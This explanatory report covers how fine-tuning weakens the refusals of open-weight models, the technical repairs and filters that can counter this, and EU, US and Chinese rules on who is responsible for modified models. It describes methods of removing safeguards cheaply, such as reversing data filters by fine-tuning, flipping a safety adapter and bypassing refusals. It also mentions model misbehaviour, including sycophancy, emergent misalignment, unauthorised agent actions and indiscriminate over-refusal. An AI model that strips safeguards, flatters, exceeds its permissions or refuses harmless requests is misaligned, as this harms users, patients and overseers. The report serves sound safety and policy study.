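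OpenAI's conclusion was about gpt-oss and the alternatives in 2025, and it can't justify releasing a model like GLM-5.3. A developer applying the same test to GLM-5.3 would have had to explain why the model added little harm when it could build complete exploits on tasks where its predecessor had scored zero. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai delayed the model's public release by about two weeks for security assessments and planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before. The delay may have improved the model's refusals, but Anthropic's results show that they were still easy to bypass.

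### Harm outside the laboratory

The clearest documented harm involves image generators. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The marginal risk is probably high, because a closed image service can block such requests and ban the user. But this misuse is deliberate, so it doesn't help us estimate how much harm accidental safety drift causes.

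The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and harder to attribute. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The rise that the NCSC described in November 2026 is a real change. Attackers reportedly broke into the European Commission's systems in October using Artex, the automated hacking software the NCSC was seeing most. Martin doesn't identify the model used in that attack or distinguish attacks using safety-stripped models from those using ordinary ones, so it isn't yet possible to tell from the rise how much harm modified models added.

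The evidence described so far on well-meant fine-tunes comes from test prompts. Seth and colleagues found that their clinical model had lost many of its refusals, but they didn't follow patients to see whether anyone acted on a dangerous answer. The invented estimate of three injuries a year could therefore be far too high or too low for a real clinic.

Real cases would also be hard to recognise. A doctor might attribute the effects of bad advice to the patient's illness. Even an investigator who traced the advice to a particular fine-tuned model would have to show that the original instruct model would have answered better. A lack of reported injuries would therefore be weak evidence that fine-tuned products are safe.

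### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

To measure the added harm from good-faith products, a clinic company could send the same anonymised patient messages to its fine-tuned model and to the instruct model, then ask doctors to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A regulator could collect injury reports and record the exact model involved. If doctors found few additional dangerous answers across many products, the case for new rules on small developers would be much weaker, regardless of refusal scores.

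Agents need a similar test that includes tool use. Developers could give the original and modified models the same tasks and permissions in a simulated office, then count unauthorised actions and estimate the harm each would have caused. The count alone could mislead, because one deleted database may do more harm than a hundred badly worded emails.

The most useful experiment on misuse by attackers would randomly assign people to ordinary tools, an unmodified open model or a safety-stripped copy of it. Participants with the unmodified model would need to be allowed to use cover stories and prefilling, as real attackers can. Comparing the two model groups would measure what the stripping added, and comparing the unmodified model with ordinary tools would measure what the original release added. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% would take about 196 people per group,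 or nearly 600 in all. If only the original release had a large effect, that would favour rules for upstream developers over rules for those who modify models.

Incident records could show whether the same pattern holds outside experiments. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. Investigators could track successful attacks instead of discovered flaws, and record whether the attackers used a closed model, an ordinary open one or a copy stripped of its safeguards. If successful attacks rose sharply after the release of a capable open model, and mostly involved people who had lacked the skill before, that would be strong evidence of added harm. If the same groups switched from resold accounts to open models and did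 about as much damage, the added harm would be small.

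## Technical ways to make fine-tuned models safer

The clinic company wants its model to keep refusing dangerous requests, so it will accept any safeguard that is cheap and doesn't make the assistant worse. A criminal will try to remove the same safeguard. How well it works against criminals therefore depends on its tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard by changing the weights. Most safeguards that help the company do almost nothing to stop a criminal. Only upstream developers can use the main exception, and they have to apply it before pretraining begins.

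### Filtering the pretraining data

Fine-tuning can quickly bring back knowledge that a model has only learned to withhold. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computing power. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the relevant documents and some without.

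Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and accepts the roughly 92% that contain fewer than two. A small classifier then decides which of the rest to discard. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which must have included a lot of harmless biology. Even so, they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

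The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 training steps. The models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In an experiment more relevant to the clinic company, the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, rapidly stopped working. A filtered model can therefore lose its refusals by accident and still have little knowledge of these subjects to reveal.

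Filtering is weaker against a determined attacker than the 10,000-step figure suggests. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the attack takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine hours on one data-centre chip. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the filter below $100, assuming the attacker has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune. The models described by O'Brien and colleagues had not fully recovered the filtered knowledge when the attack ended, so full recovery may cost more, but even $1,000 wouldn't deter an organised group.

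Maiwald and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 at most. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes such retraining as "quite expensive for an adversary", but these figures suggest that the main expense is collecting the data.

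*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It may be hard to remove what hackers need to know without removing what defenders need. A filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone supplies, for example through a web search, although a person who already has the document gains less from the model.

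### Making safeguards harder to undo

Upstream developers can also train against dangerous material instead of only leaving it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary pretraining every 50 steps to take one step that made text removed by a filter less probable. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after pretraining, raised the requirement by only about half.

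The advantage of suppression over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. Fine-tuning even the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on one data-centre chip. Suppression also made the largest model slightly worse than filtering alone did at biology, the most closely related subject it was supposed to keep.

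Other methods start from a finished model. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less:

minimise (loss on useful tasks + λ × success of the simulated attack)

Here λ sets how much weight the developer gives to resisting the attack. This method can work against the attacks the developer simulates, but the dangerous knowledge may still be in the weights, and a real attacker can use different data or train for longer. Casper says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best safeguards added after pretraining usually resist a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

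If the clinic company trained on its 10,000 conversations in batches of 16, one pass would take 625 steps. The encyclopedia experiment suggests that even harmless data can weaken a safeguard, though probably more slowly than an attack does. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist using a supplied document, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document still defeated every defence they tested. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

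### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

The clinic company can't refilter the pretraining data, but it controls its own fine-tuning. The simplest precaution is to mix in harmful requests paired with good refusals:

total loss = (1 − m) × loss on clinic conversations + m × loss on safety examples

With m at 5%, the company would add about 500 safety examples to its 10,000 conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more likely to begin its response with an answer, and the added refusals counteract this. The company would also need to include answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking for the fatal dose of a drug, or the model might learn to refuse those too.

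Other methods restrict how the weights move. If P picks out the directions that matter most for refusals, the developer can replace each update Δ with

Δ − PΔ

so that training leaves those directions alone. The difficulty is finding P. Seth and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety and ability don't have cleanly separate directions, in which case protecting one means holding back the other.

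Researchers have also compared many of these methods under the same conditions. Legal fine-tuning had cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 51.9%. Repeating the fine-tuning with the best protective method gave a refusal rate of 93.6% and a score on legal questions about ten points higher. But seven other methods, including LISA, which alternates between task data and safety data, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and left refusal rates at 22% or below. Researchers typically test a new method on their own weakened model with their own judge, so a small developer who relied on published results could easily choose one of these seven.

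A developer with more data than it needs can choose the examples that do least damage elsewhere. *SAFE-DRIFT* treats this as spending a budget. Let g be the gradient of the new task, and let F measure how sensitive the behaviour worth preserving is to each change in the weights. The method looks for a small update Δθ that

maximises −g · Δθ while keeping ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ

and then picks the training examples that together come closest to producing it. For small updates, the average rise in the probability of unwanted answers is at most about √(ρ/2). Limiting the rise to one percentage point would take a budget of 0.0002. However, real fine-tuning may move the weights too far for this approximation, and the researchers treat ρ as a setting to tune by experiment. The method also protects only the behaviour that the developer thought to include in F.

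All these precautions depend on the developer's cooperation. Someone who wants an unsafe model can simply leave them out.

### Screening by paid fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can impose precautions on unwilling customers. It can screen the training examples, add safety examples, test the finished model and check who the customer is. Screening is probably the weakest of these measures, because data with no harmful content can badly damage a model's safety, as Qi and colleagues showed with ten examples of an obedient agent. Testing the finished model can catch damage whatever its cause, at least on the prompts in the test.

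An upstream developer that releases open weights gives up all these checks and can't withdraw a bad release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI rolled back its closed GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering, but couldn't have recalled its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month.

One compromise is to publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on the developer's servers, so that nobody can run the whole model without permission. Casper says that making this secure and efficient is an open problem. The clinic company would also lose much of the independence that makes open models attractive.

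### Repairing a finished model

If tests show that a finished model has lost refusals, the company can try to repair it without more training. Weight arithmetic uses two related models, the instruct model and a version of it with extra safety training. The difference between their weights is a set of changes associated with safety, and the developer adds a fraction α of it to the fine-tuned model:

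θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + α × [θ(safer) − θ(instruct)]

Someone must first make the safer version, but the arithmetic takes only seconds. Seth and colleagues tested three variants on their clinical model and tuned the strength of each.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam score | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | none |
| After clinical fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | none |
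| Task Arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

Task Arithmetic applies the formula to the whole model, while SafeMerge sets the amount of change separately for each layer. Both recovered about half of the loss on HarmBench. SafeMerge did so without reducing medical accuracy, and in one case it turned an evasive reply about forging a prescription into a clear refusal. RESTA made the model worse on AdvBench and medicine.

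The result depends heavily on the strength of the repair. Task Arithmetic worked at α = 0.2, but at full strength it cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The larger change had evidently damaged the model in general. A company that applied it without testing the result would have made a moderately weakened assistant useless and much less safe.

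A small adapter can do a similar job. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi compare an instruct model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find directions associated with refusing. They then strengthen such a direction, v, in the weights W of the fine-tuned model:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The number λ sets the strength. Finding the directions for a small model takes a minute or two on one chip. Other developers can load the same adapter on any model derived from that instruct model.

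They averaged scores for harmful requests, cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Fine-tuning had lowered the small Llama models' average by 4.2 points, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55%. The Qwen models had lost 7.7 points and recovered 2.8, or about 36%. On harmful requests alone, the patched Llama models scored better than the instruct model, but they refused harmless requests slightly more often than before the patch. Another way of calculating v raised the Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered their score on harmless requests by 21.8, so much of the cyber gain probably came from refusing indiscriminately.

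Three of the eight Llama models got worse overall with the patch. Larger models benefited less, with an average gain of 0.6 points at 8 billion parameters and a loss of 0.4 at 27 billion. An attacker could also reverse the sign of the adapter to weaken refusals, although tools that remove refusals are already easy to find.

Related patches try to be more selective. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety adapter once per model family, then uses a few examples to set its strength in selected layers of each derivative. Across five models and four tasks, the share of harmful replies fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points and accuracy barely changed. But the tasks were exercises such as sorting news stories by topic, so the accuracy results are a poor guide to whether a patched model would still advise patients well.

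*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a patch that changes only the part of the weights most active on harmful prompts, so it should barely affect ordinary questions. The paper notes that the main alternative, further training on preferred and rejected answers, needs examples from the developer's own field that often don't exist. In a preliminary test on a public medical model, a cruder version of the patch cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, but slightly raised that of another. The unpatched model had already refused every plain harmful request in the test, so counting those refusals alone would not have shown that it needed repair.

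These studies measured refusals and harmful compliance. A patch that restores refusals may do nothing about emergent misalignment. There is better evidence that retraining on good answers reduces it.

### External filters

A filter is a separate program that checks messages before they reach the model, replies before they reach the user, or both. It doesn't rely on the model's refusals, so it can catch failures that fine-tuning caused. Suppose the clinic company's model gave unsafe replies to 3% of harmful requests. A filter that blocked 80% of those replies would reduce the rate to 0.6%. If it also blocked 1% of harmless messages, it would block about ten of them a day on an assistant that handles 1,000 messages, some perhaps from patients describing an overdose. The company should therefore send blocked messages to a nurse instead of discarding them.

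Patients can't switch this filter off, because it runs on the company's servers. But the filter isn't part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without it, perhaps just by deleting a line of code. Casper and colleagues think filters can still be very valuable to release alongside open models, since many developers will want to use them.

### What five people could do in a day

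The clinic company could spend a morning collecting a few hundred examples from public datasets, including both safety examples and harmless requests that sound alarming, and repeating its fine-tuning with them, which takes under an hour. If the new model still refused less than the instruct model, the company could try a patch at several strengths. Each strength takes seconds to apply if someone has published the safer model or adapter for that model family. The company would also need to check the licence, because the one for Seth and colleagues' library forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. It could spend the afternoon installing a filter and testing the result. Selecting data by gradients or building a new safety adapter would probably take much longer.

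Some safety repairs don't measurably reduce a model's usefulness, while others ruin it. SafeMerge didn't lower the clinical model's exam score, but RESTA lowered it by four points. In Seth and colleagues' separate tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a repair method called SCRUB reduced the model's score on maths problems to zero. Repairs can also cause unnecessary refusals, which an accuracy test may not reveal. One repair raised a programming model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 13.6% to 99.1%, compared with 78.1% for the instruct model on the same requests. Some of that increase may be a real improvement, but a model that refused almost every request, harmful or not, would score just as well.

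A repaired model can refuse most generic harmful requests and still fail on the harms most relevant to its use. After Seth and colleagues repaired their credit-risk assistant and adjusted its activations as it ran, it refused 97.5% of generic harmful requests, more than the original model had. Yet 83.3% of its replies to the unfair-lending prompts contained biased justifications, compared with 66.7% for the original.

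The company therefore has to test the exact model it will sell, with the filter and standing instructions it will use. It should choose the strength of a patch with one set of prompts and run the final check with another. If ten patched versions all had a true refusal rate of 70% on harmful requests, one could easily score 75% on a test of 100 prompts by chance, and the company would wrongly conclude that its patch was better. The company also needs to repeat the final check whenever it compresses the model or trains it on new conversations.

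## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

A less careful company may run those checks only if the law holds it responsible for the result. If the clinic company's assistant gives a patient dangerous advice, the responsible party could be the upstream developer that trained the instruct model, the clinic company that modified it, the hub that hosts the weights, or the clinic that used the assistant.

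Legal responsibility can mean duties to a regulator or liability to someone who is harmed. A regulator can demand tests or documents in advance and fine a company that doesn't produce them, even if nobody gets hurt. An injured patient can sue for compensation afterwards, and sometimes wins even though the company followed every rule. A party with no duties to the regulator may therefore still have to pay the patient.

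### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider of a model on a hub is the person who uploaded it, not the hub. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test for this.

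The original must be a general-purpose model, which usually means that it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The modification must then cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, its potential for large-scale harm across the EU). The Commission treats the change as significant if

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

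Developers who can't find out or estimate how much computation training the original model took use a fallback figure. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it isn't. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The clinic company is far below the threshold. Pretraining its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. The company used 4.8 × 10¹⁷. To become the model's provider, it would have to do about 500,000 times as much training, which would mean using five trillion tokens instead of ten million and spending about $250,000 on rented chips. Under the fallback figure, it would still have to do about 69,000 times as much.

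A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the added training data. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier who releases the weights free of charge under an open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. If the model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whatever the licence. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

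For an ordinary model, a modifier above the threshold has to describe its testing but still doesn't have to reach any particular level of safety. Exceeding the threshold would mean more paperwork for the clinic company, but its assistant wouldn't be required to refuse any requests.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would treat identical modifications differently depending on the model's size. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

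Computation is a poor measure of danger, though. Anthropic's researchers needed about 2,200 hours of chip time to remove the refusals of GLM-5.3. At the speed assumed for the clinic company's chip, that is about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, or a thousandth of the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models. A modifier could therefore remove the safeguards from one of the most capable open models and stay far below the threshold.

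Under the European Commission's guidelines, using more than a third of the original computation is only an indication that a modifier has become a provider, although the Commission's plain-language summary presents it as the threshold. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and a regulator could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals is such a change, however little computation it took. I find that reading plausible, but the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

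### Modifications below the threshold

If the clinic company isn't the provider of its modified model, it's unclear who is. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds no answer in the Act or the guidelines. It infers that the upstream developer probably remains responsible for keeping the model's documentation accurate, even after someone else modifies the model. There may be an exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark, as the clinic company would.

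The upstream developer may not know that the modified model exists, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report their changes. Orrick suggests that upstream developers use contracts to require customers to report modifications, allow audits, and cover any fines that their changes cause. This could work between two companies that negotiate a contract, but it hardly suits a model that anyone can download.

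The guidelines also don't specify whether a developer must add up its modifications over time. Orrick advises developers to keep a running total, which seems prudent, but that total wouldn't include training added by other developers. If four companies in turn each added training worth 10% of the original computation, the final model would have had 40% more training than the original, and none of the companies would have crossed the threshold.

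### Duties that depend on how people use the model

The clinic company modifies a model, but it also sells a product, which the Act calls an AI system. It is the provider of that system however little fine-tuning it did. If the system's use counts as high-risk, the company must manage the system's risks, test it against measures chosen in advance, document it and make human oversight possible. These duties are much closer to what its patients need.

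Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on what the company intends it to do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so an assistant that decides which patients need urgent care could qualify. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device under EU law and usually needs an outside assessment before sale. Devices that need this assessment can be high-risk under the Act even if their use isn't on the list. An assistant that only books appointments is probably neither a listed use nor a medical device.

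The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament approved a delay in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The medical-device rules are already in force, so a company whose assistant is a medical device can't wait until 2028 to check whether it is safe.

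One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so the clinic company still has no official standard for testing its assistant. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU postponed the deadline without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. That criticism is partly valid for small companies, since a later deadline doesn't make the same duties cheaper.

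A clinic can take on these duties too. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on someone else's AI system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. If the company sold the assistant for booking appointments and a clinic used it to sort emergencies, the clinic could become responsible for the new use.

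### Compensation in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This matters for fine-tuned models because a patient is very unlikely to be able to reconstruct how fine-tuning changed the model's refusals.

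The clinic company would be the obvious defendant, since it sells the assistant under its own name. The upstream developer might also be liable if the original model was a defective component. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who shared a model. A company that built the hobbyist's model into a commercial product would be liable for that product. It is less clear whether a free release by a large technology company counts as commercial activity.

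Hubs have more protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host generally isn't liable for illegal material that a user uploads unless it knows about the material and fails to act. A medical model that gives bad advice usually isn't illegal material.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the clinic company's fine-tuning and a clinic's own settings each made a dangerous answer somewhat more likely.

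### State laws in the United States

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models. The laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, that much computation themselves. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore appears not to be covered. The clinic company would have to do about 200 million times as much training to qualify. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

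The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the amended law probably treats small modifiers much as California's does.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, responsible for the result. Below that level, the upstream developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill would therefore have settled a question that the EU's guidelines leave open. Its opponents feared that upstream developers would stop releasing open weights if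 they were held responsible for what others did with them.

None of these measures was designed to protect a clinic's patients. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI assistant that injured three patients a year would not meet that definition. The patients would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product-liability law, and on the Food and Drug Administration if the assistant counted as a medical device.

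### Federal proposals

In September 2026 the White House reached an accord with leading AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary, so they place no duty on the clinic company or anyone else who hasn't signed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An audit could improve an open model before its release, but it can't cover derivatives that don't exist yet.

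Congress has moved away from replacing the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June House draft, the Great American AI Act, whose duties for large developers mostly copied the states'. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft could have overridden the three state laws while leaving generally applicable laws in place. The privacy association IAPP notes that it also called for cybersecurity studies focused on open-source models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block models.

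The three leading proposals in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

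The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Act is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

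Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison explains how these proposals would treat derivatives, and much depends on how "developer" is defined. If the term includes anyone who fine-tunes a model and decides whether to release it, the clinic company could need a licence or face liability, unless a size threshold excluded it. If it means only the organisation that trained the original, a court would have to decide whether the model still counts as that organisation's after a stranger has removed its safeguards. Holding the original developer responsible would make open releases very risky for upstream developers, but not doing so could leave nobody responsible for the modified copy.

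A regulator's power to block a model works best before the model's weights are public. After that, an emergency order can stop only the hosts and businesses the regulator can find.

### China's service-based rule

China's 2023 measures on generative AI take a simpler approach by putting duties on whoever offers a generative AI service to the public, even if somebody else trained the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to open and closed models alike but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures pay less attention to testing for unexpected behaviour. They therefore identify a responsible party more clearly than the EU's model rules do, but they don't ensure that this party checks whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests.

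### Comparing the legal options

Any new rule for derivatives has to deal both with developers like the clinic company, which has an address, customers and a reason to comply, and with people who upload models with their safeguards removed under invented names, who may have none of these. The table shows who would pay for each of the main options and whether it would affect anonymous publishers.

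| Option | Who bears the cost | Effect on anonymous publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on computation | Developers who make very large modifications | Almost none, since removing refusals takes little computation |
| Threshold based on measured risk | Every developer who must test to find out whether the rule applies | Covers them in theory, if a regulator can identify them |
| Rules based on use | Businesses that sell or use the product | None directly, but a business that uses their model takes on the duties |
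| Retesting before high-stakes use | The business that sells the product, and probably its customers | The same as for rules based on use |
| Upstream tests of likely modifications | Upstream developers | Indirect, by limiting which models they can start from |
| Licence terms | Upstream developers, who must enforce them | Little, beyond requests for a host to remove a model |
| Liability | The defendant, or the victim if the defendant can't pay | None unless the victim can identify them |
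| Exemptions for small developers | Users and the public, who bear any remaining risk | Removes duties that many would have ignored |

Lawmakers favor thresholds based on computation because a developer can work out in advance whether a rule applies. These thresholds also exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model on a rented chip. But Qi and colleagues severely damaged a model's safety by fine-tuning it on ten examples, and any threshold low enough to cover that would also cover ordinary developers.

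A threshold based on risk would correspond more closely to the potential harm. For example, the law could apply only to derivatives that give significant help with cyberattacks in a standard test. But a developer would have to run the test to learn whether the law applied, and the result could depend on the choice of prompts and judge. Such a threshold makes more sense for the few derivatives of the most capable models than for millions of small ones.

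Rules based on use put the duty on whoever deploys the model in a setting where it could cause harm. A clinic knows that it is dealing with patients, whereas the maker of a general-purpose derivative may not know that the model is used in medicine. The main weakness of such rules is that they do nothing to stop criminals who use models for cyberattacks, since criminals won't comply. They can also miss products that people start using for sensitive purposes, such as a general chatbot that people ask about their medication.

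The most useful form of such a rule would be a duty to retest the exact model before high-stakes use and after every later change. The duty could be light, because a short automated comparison is cheap and would probably catch the worst safety losses. But a company could pick an easy test, so a regulator would need to specify the prompts and the judge, keep some prompts secret, and require a comparison with the instruct model. I think this option fits accidental safety drift best, though it would catch emergent misalignment only if the test included many innocent questions.

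Upstream developers should test for deliberate removal of safeguards by removing their own model's refusals before release and measuring what the result can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. There are few such developers, most can afford the testing, and nobody controls the weights after release. Strangers will almost certainly try to remove the refusals within days, so the difficulty of foreseeing every modification is a weak excuse for not testing this one. It is a fair objection for very large modifications, such as one using a third of the original computation. The Commission itself doubts that upstream developers can reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change systemic risk.

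A more serious objection is that a country can enforce its rules only on developers within its jurisdiction. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, notes that developers who want to modify a model increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, which are both Chinese. If American rules discouraged American releases, small developers could use Chinese models even more. The institute instead proposes giving laboratories legal protection to cooperate on security if they agree to release open models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. This would reward testing, but a promised schedule could put pressure on the evaluators to approve a model.

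Banning foreign open models would remove that escape route, but it would also hurt companies like the clinic's. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter organised by Nvidia against possible American limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google joined it late, and Anthropic did not join. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such limits, but they would still harm legitimate users.

Without any new law, an upstream developer can use licence terms to forbid dangerous uses and require anyone who passes on a derivative to keep the original warnings. But enforcement is poor. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models despite an explicit ban, and some uploaders replace the original licence with a looser one.

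EU law also limits how strict a licence can be if the upstream developer wants to keep the open-source exemption. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A developer would lose the exemption by banning commercial use or by requiring services with many users to get a separate licence. The Commission accepts safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. It would probably accept a ban on using the model to build weapons, but it might not accept a duty to report every fine-tune to the upstream developer, even though such reports could close the gap that Orrick identifies.

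Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator thought of. Its effect depends on

expected payout = extra injuries × damages per injury × chance that a claim succeeds

In the earlier clinic example, fine-tuning caused about three extra injuries a year. If each injury led to a $50,000 claim and one claim in twenty succeeded, the clinic company could expect to pay an average of $7,500 a year. That is far more than an automated safety test costs, so even weak liability would make testing worthwhile. But if patients can't tell that the model caused their injuries, the expected payout is close to zero. A five-person company may also have too little money to pay for one serious injury, so the law might need to require insurance.

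Lawmakers can also encourage disclosure by offering developers protection from liability. The RISE Act, an American bill described by VentureBeat, would shield developers who publish their evaluation methods, known failures and instructions to the model. Developers would have to update this information within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. Doctors would remain liable to their patients. This is reasonable when a doctor checks each answer and has the information to judge it. It is much less suitable for an assistant that answers patients directly, and the bill's protection wouldn't cover non-professional use.

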